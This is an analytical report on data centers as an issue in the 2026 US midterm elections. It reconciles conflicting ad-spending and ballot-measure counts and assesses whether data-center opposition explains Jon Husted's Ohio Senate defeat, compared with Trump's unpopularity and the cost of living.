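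In the week of the memo, Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin, released an ad attacking a Democrat as "Data Center David Crowley". *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers* (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026) reports that Tiffany had called data centers "exciting new technology" in January and had voted a month earlier for a bill to speed up their construction. The two disagreed about the state's tax break, which Tiffany wanted to repeal and Crowley did not, but neither supported a moratorium.

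Chuck Gray won the Republican primary for Wyoming's open House seat on 18 August, the date of the memo, after promising in his ads to "stop data centers". He also called for a federal ban. Republican primary voters in one of the most conservative states were evidently already wary of data centers before the memo.

The Absecon Group's analysis shows how little support for the industry remained among candidates. It found 717 campaigns with online ads mentioning data centers, and 685 of them took a clear position. Ten defended the industry, while 636 criticized it or called for more regulation. Apparently 342 of those critics were Democrats and 236 were Republicans. (Greenwood presents the party figures as a breakdown of all 717, but with 58 independents and others they add up to exactly 636.)

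### Trump's defense and Climate Power's advice

Trump defended data centers more combatively as other Republicans retreated. On 31 August, the day Build American AI announced its campaign, he wrote that communities should refuse data centers only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor". Those that wanted to be rich should "let Data Reign". Axios reported that he also warned, "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame." Some of his followers were confused or annoyed. In the Annenberg survey from early summer, 54 percent of Republicans opposed a new data center in their community.

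Trump told Punchbowl News that Texas Governor Abbott's change of course was "a mistake", but the industry group Build American AI praised Abbott for finding the right balance by making companies pay for what they use. The group seems to have decided that it could protect data center construction only by accepting conditions, while Trump was arguing against local resistance altogether.

Aaron Ford, the Democratic candidate for governor of Nevada, used Trump's August comments to say that Governor Joe Lombardo and the president were in "lockstep on data centers". James Henson, who directs the Texas Politics Project at the University of Texas, told Bedayn and colleagues that the White House looked tone deaf at best, and at worst indifferent to the interests of other Republican candidates.

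Climate Power, an environmental group that supports Democrats, advised the party to use this contrast. It sent a memo to the Democratic National Committee, the party's Senate and House campaign committees, the Democratic Governors Association and likely 2028 presidential candidates. The group wrote that "Trump owns the party's position", even if individual Republicans now wanted limits, according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash*.

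The memo recommended that Democrats unite around three principles: technology companies should pay their own way, data centers should run on clean energy, and communities should have a "real say". It left Democrats to debate whether they also wanted a temporary moratorium. Apart from clean energy, the principles were close to the position the NRSC thought a Republican could win with. Because the policies were so similar, Climate Power had good reason to center its argument on Trump.

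In Ohio, Brown was already campaigning on who should pay for data centers and on local control. The advice about Trump probably mattered more there, because Trump came to the state and defended data centers beside the opponent Brown was trying to blame for them.

### Why the advertising totals differ

News outlets and campaign groups published very different totals for advertising about data centers, mostly because they covered different dates and used different definitions of a data center ad.

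| Source | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwood (Absecon Group) | 2026, to September | Campaigns' ads on YouTube and Meta | $3.26 million |
| AdImpact | 2026, to late August | Broadcast ads with data centers as one of up to three tagged issues | $7.6 million |
| MPR News (NPR, using AdImpact data) | January–August | Ads mentioning data centers in races for governor, House and Senate | over $45 million |
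| Tech Oversight Project | 2026 campaign, to October | Ads about AI and holding technology companies accountable | $60 million |
| Newsweek | 2026 midterms | Probably Democratic ads only | $140 million |
| Otterbein and Thompson (AdImpact data) | General election, to 31 October | Ads about data centers by campaigns and outside groups | $173 million |

AdImpact's $7.6 million and NPR's $45 million both come from AdImpact's data and cover nearly the same months, but NPR used a much broader definition. NPR's total for the Georgia governor's race alone was $12.8 million, more than AdImpact's total for the whole country. AdImpact's total must also exclude most of Byron Donalds's $2.5 million ad in Florida, because AdImpact named Brown as the top advertiser with $2.4 million.

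The $173 million total adds spending from September and October, when campaigns do much of their advertising. It is probably also based on a broad definition, because spending under the narrow definition would have had to grow more than twentyfold in two months to reach that amount. If so, the total includes the full price of some ads that were mostly about something else. It excludes the primaries, which helps explain why Democrats account for $140 million of it and Republicans for only $28 million. The parties were almost equal in NPR's count, but more than half of the Republican money in that count was spent in Georgia, much of it on attacks in the primary for governor.

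Newsweek's $140 million matches the Democratic share of the $173 million, so it is most likely the same AdImpact figure without the Republican and independent ads.

The $60 million figure is the hardest to interpret. It appears in *The AI Election* (2026) by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter regulation of large technology companies. The group searched television captions and online ad libraries for terms such as "data center", "big tech" and "kids online", and found ads in 136 races for Congress and governor. This method can find ads but cannot show what most of them cost, and the group attributes the $60 million only to "some estimates". A total for such a wide subject should be larger than one for data centers alone, so the $60 million is almost certainly too low. The group acknowledged that it had probably missed some ads because it had no access to AdImpact's data.

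The $173 million is the best of these figures for the general election. More than half of it, about $95 million, went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. The full $173 million was only about 1.5 percent of the $11.87 billion that AdImpact's *Election Day Insights Center* (2026) gives for all political advertising in the 2026 midterms.

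## The vote of 3 November 2026 and what officials did next

Brown beat Husted by about two percentage points in the unofficial count, and voters in 18 Ohio communities voted against data centers on all 21 local measures. The NRSC had warned AI companies that politicians elsewhere would avoid data centers if Husted lost. Most of the governors elected that day want stricter rules for data centers, but they had said so before the election, and there is little sign that Husted's defeat changed anyone's position in the first few weeks.

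### The Senate and governor's races

The Associated Press called the Senate race for Brown just after 11 p.m. With 87 percent of the vote counted, Brown had 48.6 percent and Husted 46.5 (Zuckerman and Tobias, 2026, *Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown makes comeback with Senate win*). Stevenson reported CNN figures of 48.5 and 46.6 with 88 percent counted. Husted would have needed to win the remaining votes by about 14 points to catch up. The final margin could still differ from the election-night lead by a point or so.

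Brown lost to Bernie Moreno by 3.6 points in 2024, so the margin moved about 5.5 points in his favor. His share of the vote rose by only two points, while Husted's was three and a half points lower than Moreno's. Minor candidates gained the difference and together received almost 5 percent, more than twice Brown's lead.

Amy Acton won the Ohio governor's race, the first Democrat to do so since 2006. *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL, lists Ohio with Texas, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa among the states where Democrats ended long Republican control of the governor's office. The report does not list Ohio among the states where Democrats newly took full control of the government, so Acton will probably have to work with Republicans in at least one chamber of the legislature.

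Democrats also won both chambers of Congress, according to *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026). Besides Ohio, they took Republican Senate seats in Texas, North Carolina and South Carolina. Those four seats were exactly enough for a Senate majority if the party lost none of its own.

### Ohio's 21 ballot measures

The 21 measures came from 18 communities, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. The number of measures is higher because Wilmington, a city in southwest Ohio, voted separately on four pieces of land. These were the main questions:

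| Community | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wilmington | Rezone four parcels for a data center | Rejected, by about 80% on each |
| Perry | Make data centers that take tax incentives guarantee their promised tax revenue | Passed, with more than 87% |
| Piqua | Ban data centers in the city | Passed, by about 2 to 1 |
| Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon, Sunbury, Trenton | Ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts | Passed |
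| Granville, Hubbard, Upper Sandusky, Urbana | Ban data centers, possibly only those above 25 megawatts | Passed |
| Ashville | Keep the village's agreement with EdgeConneX | Went against the agreement |
| Grove City, Pataskala | Restrict large data centers | Passed |

Wilmington had rezoned land from rural residential to light industrial for a proposed $6 billion data center. Opponents turned in 1,529 signatures in March to force a referendum, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. They needed 1,122, or 35 percent of the city's turnout in the last election for governor, compared with 10 percent in Ashville.

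Perry's measure was the mildest, and it had the highest support of any Ohio measure with a published margin. Data centers can still open in the village, but one that accepts tax incentives has to take out a bond that pays the village if the promised tax revenue does not arrive.

Voters in Piqua, north of Dayton, went furthest. They banned data centers and removed the mayor, the vice mayor and a third commissioner for approving a Meta project there a year earlier, The Highland County Press reported. The link between decision and punishment is much clearer for the commissioners, who voted for a particular project in their own city, than for Husted, who never had a vote on a data center.

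Reports disagree about how many of the other measures were complete bans. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four communities with a 25-megawatt limit and five, including Piqua, with outright bans. But the Highland County Press reports that nine communities, including Trenton, copied the limit in Conserve Ohio's proposed constitutional amendment. Trapnell probably described some of those limits as outright bans. Adding Trenton to Trapnell's nine communities gives ten, the number in The Blade's *Ohio voters reject large data centers in all 10 communities* (2026). The difference between a limit and a ban matters little for the projects that caused the fights, since nearly all of them would use far more than 25 megawatts, but a limit still allows a hospital or a small company to put up a server building.

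Some bans may not apply to the projects that prompted them. In June, Smartland Energy proposed a 150-megawatt gas plant near Upper Sandusky, a city of fewer than 7,000 people, and planned to sell the power to a data center that another company would build next door. Angela Huffman, a farmer who leads Farm Action, a group that opposes corporate concentration in agriculture, described the site as "right outside" the city. If the site is outside the city limits, the new ban would not apply unless the city annexed the land. Trenton's voters approved their limit after Amazon had begun building there.

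Ashville's measure, on the village's agreement with EdgeConneX, came from the petition that the Ohio Supreme Court had ordered the village to hand over in August. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) lists Ashville among the central Ohio towns that voted to restrict large data centers, which in Ashville meant voting down the agreement.

The results overstate how Ohioans as a whole would vote on a ban. Most of these communities voted because opponents had organized there and collected signatures, often against a particular project. Pike County, where many people wanted OpenAI's campus, had no such vote. But opposition extended beyond the 18 communities that voted. Ohio had 125 local moratoriums before election day (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). In March, Axios had counted at least 18 communities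 that had passed or only considered one.

### Why national counts range from 41 to 47

CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states on 3 November, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and Trapnell uses the same total. Slade and colleagues, writing for the left-leaning campaign outlet More Perfect Union, count 47, also in 10 states. Both totals include 21 measures in Ohio, so the six extra measures must be in other states.

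Trapnell counts seven measures in Illinois and one each in California, Florida, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin. Ohio's 21 bring the total to 34, which leaves seven in the two remaining states, one of which is probably Maine. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), an online tracker, explains that Maine's secretary of state does not report local questions, so results have to come from each town. CNBC published its count the day after the election and could easily have missed a few small towns, while More Perfect Union published a week later.

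The other likely reason is that the counts use different definitions of a data center measure. Redbud Consulting includes zoning votes and nonbinding advisory questions, and keeps measures from earlier in 2026 separate. Port Washington, Wisconsin, had already voted by April, 66 percent to 34, to require public approval of tax districts worth $10 million or more. That vote could appear in a count for the whole year but not in one for 3 November. More Perfect Union calls all 47 measures "moratoriums", a term too narrow for Perry's bond or Wilmington's rezoning.

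A third figure, "nearly 40", comes from Mahoney (2026), *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, which counts towns instead of measures. Four of CNBC's 41 measures were in Wilmington, so the measures come from 38 communities, and data centers lost in 37 of those communities.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an additional review for industrial developments, including data centers. More Perfect Union is less clear about the losses, because Slade and colleagues first write that all but one of the 47 measures passed, with eight still being counted, and later that 44 passed. "Passed" is also confusing because voters in Wilmington and in Boulder City, Nevada, restricted data centers by voting no.

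Slade and colleagues report that 77 percent of the 265,967 votes cast nationwide on these measures favored restrictions. That total is small compared with the several million votes cast in Ohio alone.

### What Ohio's officials did after the vote

Ohio's legislature had passed no new law on data centers by late November. Conserve Ohio asked legislators to pass a 12-month moratorium on all data center development before the session ends in December. "You cannot look away now," the group told elected officials. A moratorium would go much further than House Bill 646, which the same legislators had failed to pass in June.

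Any change to the tax breaks would mainly affect future projects. Senator Brian Chavez, who presented the June bill, conceded that long-term commitments limited what the legislature could do, according to WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws* (2026).

Governor Mike DeWine's pause on new exemptions was the only statewide restriction in force after the election. He had imposed it in May, so it was not a response to Husted's loss. In early August he said, "That will continue until I leave office," WYSU reported.

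Acton will therefore have to decide in January whether to keep the pause. During the campaign she promised a "conditional moratorium" on projects that did not meet her terms, but she did not clearly promise to end the exemption. She announced the plan in July, before Husted lost in November, and the election gave her the power to act on it.

Brown may have changed his position on a moratorium during the fall campaign. In the summer he had avoided calling for one and had kept to tax breaks, electricity costs and local control. Slade and colleagues write that he did call for one, and link to an October article in *The Guardian*. A senator can vote for a federal moratorium but cannot stop a project in Ohio on his own.

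Opponents of data centers face a harder task in 2027, partly because they will need more signatures to put their constitutional amendment on the ballot. The requirement is 10 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor. For the 2026 ballot, that was 413,487 signatures, based on the 2022 vote. The 2027 requirement is based on the 2026 vote, and record turnout has raised it, according to Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*.

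Business groups continued to defend the industry. A week after the vote, the state's largest business organization promoted a report that data centers had added more than $9 billion to Ohio's economy in 2025 (Kasler, 2026, *Voters pushed back on data centers*). That is roughly 1 percent of the state's output. The statewide figure does not address the concerns of residents in Piqua and Ashville, who mostly objected to what a data center would do to their own towns.

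### What governors-elect and Congress promised

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, tracked the positions of 34 winning candidates for governor. Thirty-two supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 of those supported a ban or moratorium, KSL reported. More Perfect Union counted only six governors in favor of a moratorium, so Data Center Watch probably used a broader definition. On either count, most of the winners want to regulate data centers without a ban or moratorium.

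In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate statewide moratorium on data center approvals and construction. If enacted, it could affect far more projects than anything Acton has proposed, because Texas had passed Virginia in data center growth by August.

David Crowley of Wisconsin opposed any moratorium when the NRSC wrote its memo. Later in the campaign, under pressure from his Republican opponent, Tom Tiffany, he supported a moratorium and the repeal of Wisconsin's sales-tax exemption. Two days after winning, he told the Associated Press he was discussing possible proposals, including disclosure of water and energy use, proof of community support for a project, and protection for ratepayers and taxpayers. His shift fits the memo's general prediction that politicians would turn against data centers, but Tiffany's attacks explain it better than the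 Ohio race, which was not yet over when Crowley changed his position.

Before November, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to halt construction of AI data centers, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, had supported a moratorium. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that someone would probably propose a moratorium again in the new Congress, but that its support was uncertain. He expected Democrats to push for mandatory rules instead of the voluntary standards in Husted's bill.

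Two existing proposals show how different those rules could be:

- The GRID Savings Act would make data centers that need at least 150 megawatts cover the grid costs they cause.
- The GRID Act, which has supporters in both parties, would stop new data centers that need at least 20 megawatts from connecting to the grid at all.

The first is close to what Brown promised in his advertisements. The second would do more to hold down capacity prices, but it would force nearly every large data center to use on-site power. More communities could then end up with a gas plant next door, like Millersport.

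At least 47 winning candidates for Congress had run on a federal moratorium, and 17 of them took seats from Republicans, according to Slade and colleagues. Those 47 are less than a tenth of Congress. Trump could also veto any bill, and supporters would need two thirds of both chambers to override him.

### How companies responded

On 5 November, OpenAI published a list of commitments to communities near its data centers and asked policymakers to write "clear rules for how the industry builds". The company probably started work on the list well before election night. Its Pike County campus also gave it a reason to seek goodwill in Ohio.

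The Data Center Coalition said developers had to keep building trust with communities. Speaking about the midterms as a whole, Dan Diorio, an official at the coalition, said he expected winners who had promised moratoriums to try to deliver them, and warned that towns would lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies.

John Ashford, who runs the public relations firm Hawthorn Group, told Edwards that the industry faced "a fundamentally new political reality". He urged companies to work with communities and communicate better with new legislators. His advice resembled the NRSC's request in August, and both he and the NRSC had an interest in persuading companies to spend money on their image.

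### The memo's forecast

The NRSC predicted that if politicians blamed data centers for Husted's defeat, they would "not go near the next one". News outlets immediately linked data centers to his defeat. Lotz (2026) mentioned the committee's warning and Brown's "face of data centers" attack in Axios' report on the result, *Democrat Sherrod Brown secures comeback win in Ohio Senate race*. Zuckerman and Tobias wrote that data center expansion had "played heavily" in the campaign.

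For the forecast to be right, though, Ohio would have to have changed what officials did. Most of the restrictions and promises that followed the vote had begun earlier:

| Action | Status in November | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| DeWine's pause on sales-tax exemptions | In force | May 2026 |
| Ohio's local bans and limits | Approved by voters | Campaigns before the election |
| House Bill 646 | Not passed | March 2026, rewritten in June |
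| Acton's conditional moratorium | Promise | July 2026 |
| Hinojosa's moratorium in Texas | Promise | During the campaign |
| Crowley's rules in Wisconsin | Under discussion | During the campaign |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's construction halt | Proposed, not law | Before the election |
| Conserve Ohio's 12-month moratorium | Request to legislators | After the vote |
| OpenAI's community commitments | Company policy | Published two days after the vote |

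Only the last two came after the vote, and neither is a government decision. *Newsweek* also reported that more cities moved to ban data centers in the following week, which fits the forecast. But those cities could just as easily have been responding to the ballot measures in ten states as to the Ohio Senate race.

Politicians could see from other contests that data centers were a political risk. A proposed data center in Utah had helped unseat the president of the state senate and two county commissioners, and Piqua's voters had recalled three commissioners over Meta's project. In Texas, Clayton Tucker became the first Democrat to win the office of agriculture commissioner since 1986. He told the Associated Press that his pledge to fight data centers was critical because ranchers everywhere were afraid of losing their water.

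Abbott had paused new grid connections for data centers, and Tiffany had attacked Crowley as too friendly to the industry, yet both lost. Republicans could conclude that the two had changed course too late, or that opposing data centers was not enough to save a candidate in a bad year for the party.

The committee was right that the campaign against data centers would reach well beyond Ohio, though it already had by August. Its phrase "not go near the next one" was too strong. Of the 34 governors Data Center Watch tracked, 20 supported tighter rules but not a ban or moratorium, and Crowley was working out the terms on which Wisconsin would accept new projects. Tim Profeta, an energy policy expert at Duke University, told Edwards that he would not be surprised if new Democratic leaders paused development while they studied it. He expected them to look for ways to allow responsible projects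 afterward, as the Democratic governors of Virginia and New Jersey were already doing.

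## How far data centers explain Husted's defeat

Husted probably lost some votes over data centers, but Trump's unpopularity and the cost of living explain his defeat better. Husted's share of the vote was about the same as Trump's approval rating in Ohio, and Republicans lost much more ground in Texas, where voters were less worried about data centers. To decide the race, data centers would also have had to change more votes than early reports suggested, because Brown's lead grew from about two points on election night to nearly five the next day.

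### How many votes would have changed the result

ABC News' *How Democrats flipped the Senate blue* (2026) lists 2,301,042 votes for Brown and 2,077,748 for Husted as of midday on 4 November, with an estimated 98 percent of the vote counted. Brown's lead of 223,294 votes was about 4.8 percent of the total. He had lost to Bernie Moreno by 3.6 points in 2024, so the margin moved about 8.4 points in his favor, roughly three points more than the swing based on election-night figures.

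Husted would have won if about 112,000 of Brown's voters, or about one in 40 Ohio voters, had chosen him instead. Each switch would have narrowed the gap by two votes.

If data centers moved one voter in 100 from Husted to Brown, they would account for two points of Brown's lead, and he would still have won by almost three points without them. The same shift would have decided the race if the final margin had stayed at the 1.9 points CNN reported on election night.

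Such voters were most likely Republicans who voted for Brown. In the June Fox News poll, 13 percent of Republicans supported him. Republicans were 41 percent of the likely voters in *Ohio General Election 2026* (2026), a poll from late October, so Brown's Republican supporters were perhaps 5 percent of the electorate. Unless data centers also won over many independents, they would have had to be the deciding reason for nearly half of this group to explain Husted's defeat. But the June poll came a month before Brown's first data center ad, so many of these Republicans probably had other reasons for supporting him.

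### The evidence that data centers were decisive

The NRSC's unpublished polling found that data centers were Husted's biggest problem, but that polling now looks like weak evidence. The committee told AI companies in August that the race was a "dead heat", and its chairman called it "dead-even" in early October. Husted then lost by nearly five points. Either the committee's polls were too favorable to him or it described them too favorably.

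Democrats' ad spending is somewhat better evidence. Campaigns test their messages, and Democrats would probably not have spent nearly $28 million on data center ads in Ohio if their research had shown that voters didn't care. But they and their allies also spent heavily on other subjects, which suggests that data centers were one of several good arguments against Husted.

Voters rejected data centers by about four to one in Wilmington and two to one in Piqua, but a person could vote against a data center and for Husted on the same ballot. In the June Fox News poll, most Republicans who opposed having a data center nearby still supported him.

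Gearino's October report describes the mood in one Republican-leaning suburb of Columbus before the election. It cannot show how many people there changed their vote for senator.

### What voters told exit pollsters

News outlets drew nearly opposite conclusions from the exit polls. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority of voters called data centers a top issue. The Times Leader's *AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that data center regulation "wasn't among the top issues for most voters".

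Different questions probably explain most of the disagreement. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centers were "a major factor" for over half of voters nationwide but not the most important issue. A voter can say that prices, health care, Trump and data centers were all major factors. *Reason*'s "top issue" most likely refers to the "major factor" result.

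The Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states and asked a stricter question, which was what they considered the most important issue facing the country. About four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy (PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026)). That leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined, including health care, immigration and data centers.

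CBS also found that big majorities opposed a data center in their community, nationally and in every Senate battleground. Most of the opponents voted for Democrats, and CBS concluded that their opposition had helped Democratic candidates. It may have, but the figures don't prove it. Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to oppose data centers, so most opponents would have voted Democratic even if the issue had changed nobody's mind. Most Republicans also opposed a local data center, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

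Two other polls asked which party voters preferred on data centers. In an October *New York Times*/Siena poll, Ohioans thought the Democratic Senate candidate would do a better job on the issue than the Republican by 10 points, according to a message Brown sent his supporters (Brown, *New York Times/Siena*, 2026). Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters in a Hart Research exit poll for Climate Power, the group that had urged them to campaign on data centers (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026).

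Democrats' 10-point lead on data centers in Ohio was only slightly larger than Brown's overall lead of 8 points in a separate poll two weeks earlier. People tend to say that the candidate they already support would handle most issues better. Democrats also led by 10 points on health care, so data centers were not an unusually strong issue for them in Ohio. The Hart result suggests a bigger advantage across the battleground states, but Climate Power had an interest in showing that its advice had worked.

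### The polls from summer to November

Public polls show no growth in Brown's lead during the fall, when Democrats bought most of their ads about data centers. The lead should have grown if the issue had steadily pulled voters away from Husted. The summer average below combines the two Fox News polls and the AARP poll.

| Poll | Date | Brown's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three summer polls | June–August | 6.3 points |
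| Rasmussen Reports | published 25 September | 3 points |
| Marist Poll | 24–27 September | 8 points |
| *Ohio General Election 2026* | 26–29 October | 2 points |
| Vote count, 98 percent complete | 4 November | 4.8 points |

Brown's lead in the three fall polls averaged 4.3 points, close to his margin of victory. *Poll Shows Ohio Voters Mad at Trump as Dems Maintain Small Leads* (Schladen, 2026) reports that a mid-October poll also showed small leads for Brown and Amy Acton, the Democrat running for governor.

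There are so few polls that the apparent two-point fall from summer to autumn could easily be chance, and data centers may still have helped Brown hold his lead. But the polls are hard to reconcile with a late surge against Husted over data centers.

In the late October poll, Acton led Vivek Ramaswamy by 52 percent to 46 in the governor's race, while Brown led Husted by only 50 to 48. Ramaswamy had promised to halt new data centers until companies met his conditions, and he had not been called their "face" all summer, as Husted had. Other things being equal, an unusual burden from data centers should have left Husted further behind than Ramaswamy, but Ramaswamy had weaknesses of his own. A month earlier, Marist found the opposite order, with Brown ahead by 8 points and Acton by 6.

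### Trump and the cost of living

David Niven, the University of Cincinnati political scientist, told *Newsweek* before the election that "the biggest factor right now is that Trump's popularity has plummeted." Stevenson reported that Niven said Trump had given away the advantage Republicans otherwise have in Ohio, and that a Brown victory would begin as "a reaction to Trump". Niven once worked for a Democratic governor, but Ohio polls support his argument.

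In the late October poll, 45 percent of likely voters in Ohio approved of Trump and 54 percent disapproved. (Niven said Trump's net approval was minus 20, which is too low for Ohio and was probably a national figure.) Husted won about 45 percent of the vote, matching Trump's approval rating, and a Republican senator with no particular liability might well have done about the same.

The match could be partly coincidence. Husted may have lost some Trump supporters over data centers and made up for them with voters who disliked Trump. Trump also defended data centers throughout the fall, so the issue may have lowered his own rating a little. Still, these figures show no sign that many Trump supporters abandoned Husted.

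Many Ohioans also told pollsters that Trump influenced their vote. In Marist Poll's *Midterm Elections in Ohio, September 2026* (2026), 41 percent of registered voters said their vote for Congress was mainly a vote against Trump, 25 percent said it was a vote for him, and one third said he was not much of a factor. The question was about Congress in general, but most people who wanted to vote against Trump presumably did so in the Senate race too.

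The cost of living is hard to separate from Trump, because it was one of the main reasons people disapproved of him. CBS News' *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026) attributed his falling popularity to the Iran war and high fuel and living costs. In the October poll, 49 percent of likely voters in Ohio rated the economy "poor" and 28 percent called it good or excellent. Nationally, CBS News concluded from its exit polls that the economic issues that helped Trump win in 2024 had "dragged down his party in 2026".

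Vice President JD Vance, whose old seat Husted was defending, said the "obvious" reason Republicans had lost was the Iran war. ABC's voter poll suggested voters were more focused on government corruption and the cost of living. These accounts disagree about which of Trump's problems mattered most, but all of the problems are national. *Ohio GOP endures bruising election night, after years of decisive wins* (Donaldson, 2026) describes the losses of many other Republican candidates in Ohio. Most of those candidates had not spent six years promoting data centers, but the national explanations also fit their losses.

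### Brown's appeal and Husted's weaknesses

Brown did better than an ordinary Democrat would have. Marist found him 8 points ahead of Husted when Democrats led by 3 on the generic congressional ballot, and he won independents 58 percent to 33. The gap between those two leads gives him a personal advantage of about five points, more than his final margin. Without that advantage, Brown might well have lost.

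Data centers could account for part of this advantage, which reflects everything voters liked about Brown and disliked about Husted. But Brown had a similar advantage in 2024, before data centers became an issue, when he ran 7.6 points ahead of his party's presidential ticket. The two comparisons use different races and are only approximate. Still, if the attacks on Husted had been unusually effective, Brown's advantage should have grown, and there is no evidence that it did.

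The shift in the political mood toward Democrats can account for most of Brown's improvement since 2024. In October 2024, a majority of Marist's Ohio sample preferred the Republican candidate for Congress, and 46 percent preferred the Democrat. By September 2026, Democrats led 50 to 47. Their margin therefore improved by at least seven points, while Brown's improved by 8.4.

Niven thought Ohioans had become much more Republican over a dozen years without becoming equally conservative, which left an opening for a candidate who could convince them he was on their side. In their report on the result, Zuckerman and Tobias attributed Brown's victory to his emphasis on affordability, which he campaigned on well beyond his data center ads.

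Husted was poorly placed to respond. *All Eyes on Corruption in the Buckeye State* (Smedley and Tang, 2026) reports an Ohio survey from late August in which 51 percent said that "lowering costs for working families" did not describe him well, and 28 percent said it did. His ratings for fighting inflation and standing up to corruption were almost the same. Smedley and Tang work for Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, so the choice of questions may have put him at a disadvantage. But the results fit his larger problem of being an appointed senator from the party in power when people were unhappy about prices.

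### How Ohio compares with other states

Democrats gained seven Senate seats, by ABC's count on 4 November. If data centers had been the main reason for Husted's defeat, Ohio should have moved toward the Democrats more than states where people were less concerned about data centers. The table compares the Senate results in ABC's report with the 2024 presidential vote.

| State | President, 2024 | Senate, 2026 | Shift toward Democrats |
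|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Trump by 13.7 points | Democrat by 12 points | 26 points |
| Georgia | Trump by 2.2 points | Democrat by 18 points | 20 points |
| Ohio | Trump by 11.2 points | Democrat by 4.8 points | 16 points |
| Maine | Harris by 6.9 points | Democrat by 7.5 points | under 1 point |

Texas is the most useful comparison. In late August, Navigator Research asked 600 likely voters in each of Alaska, Iowa, Ohio and Texas the same questions (*Expanding the Battleground*, 2026). Smedley and Tang report that data centers and rising utility rates ranked higher as concerns in Ohio than in the other three states. Yet the shift was 10 points bigger in Texas, even though Ohio's Democratic candidate had a long record of running ahead of his party. Democrats also won the Senate race in Iowa, which Trump had carried by 13 points.

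The comparison with Texas has two problems. Data centers were an issue there too, since the state had its own building boom and Gina Hinojosa was campaigning for a moratorium in the governor's race. Some of the shift in Texas was also probably a reaction to the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton. He was the state's attorney general, and his own party's legislators had impeached him in 2023 before the state senate acquitted him.

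The size of the shift against a Republican candidate depends heavily on which earlier election is the baseline. In Maine, Senator Susan Collins, the Republican who lost, had long been more popular than her party. She won by 8.6 points in 2020, so the shift from her last race was about 16 points. In Ohio, the shift was 16 points from the presidential vote but only 8.4 from Brown's 2024 race. By either measure, Ohio's shift does not stand out.

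A better test would compare Ohio townships that have a disputed project, such as American Township near Lima, with similar townships that have none, measuring how far Husted fell behind Moreno's 2024 vote in each. A bigger drop near the projects would suggest that local anger had hurt him. An equal drop would not fully rule out data centers as a cause, because the capacity price and Brown's ads reached voters all over the state. Towns that voted on a ballot measure would be less reliable for this test, since a measure can bring out people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

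### Newsweek's scorecard

The day after the election, Newsweek reported that members of Congress with the most pro-AI records were the most likely to lose. The magazine had rated every member from 1, an "AI Skeptic", to 5, an "AI Booster". Of the 15 House Republicans who lost, 13 were boosters. The magazine also listed Husted among the boosters who lost Senate races.

This proves little about AI or data centers, because almost any swing against Republicans would have produced a similar result. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers, compared with 1.97 for Democrats. Showing that being a booster hurt Republicans' chances would require comparing those who lost with those who survived, and *Newsweek* gave no figure for the survivors. If four fifths of House Republicans were boosters and 15 House Republicans lost for reasons unrelated to AI, there would be about a 40 percent chance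 that at least 13 of the losers were boosters.

House members who lose in a bad year also usually represent closely divided districts, so a fair comparison would include only Republicans in similarly competitive seats.

*Newsweek*'s Senate figures are wrong. It wrote that "two of the five" defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40 percent. The magazine may have reached 60 percent by adding Darlene Graham of South Carolina, whom it mentioned because she received a lot of money from AI donors, not because of her score. It also named Ashley Hinson of Iowa as one of the boosters who lost, but she was a House member running for an open Senate seat, not a sitting senator.

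Gabe Evans of Colorado doesn't fit the theory well. He co-wrote the House bill meant to protect ratepayers from data center costs, yet he is on the list of defeated boosters. Voters may have thought his bill too weak or voted on other issues, and the scorecard doesn't show which.

### Why an issue few voters rank first can still matter

Few people chose data centers as their most important issue, but Brown's ads connected them to two issues that Ohioans already cared about a great deal, corruption and the cost of living. In Navigator's August survey, which let respondents choose up to five top priorities for Congress, 53 percent of Ohioans chose corruption and 52 percent chose the cost of living, far ahead of health care at 37 percent. Forty-nine percent blamed rising costs on corporate greed and price gouging.

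A data center that received a tax break fits both complaints. Voters could see that a politician had welcomed a rich company, which paid less tax while ordinary people's electricity bills went up. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told *Newsweek* that the election was "about costs and corruption" and that data centers had left people feeling that the companies had used the system to their advantage. It is usually hard to blame one senator for prices, but Brown could name a cause that people could see from the road and show video of Husted praising it.

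The Associated Press similarly reported that skepticism of data centers "often blended with the fight for affordability". Exit polls that ask voters to name a single issue, as the Fox News polls did in the summer, therefore probably understate how much data centers mattered.

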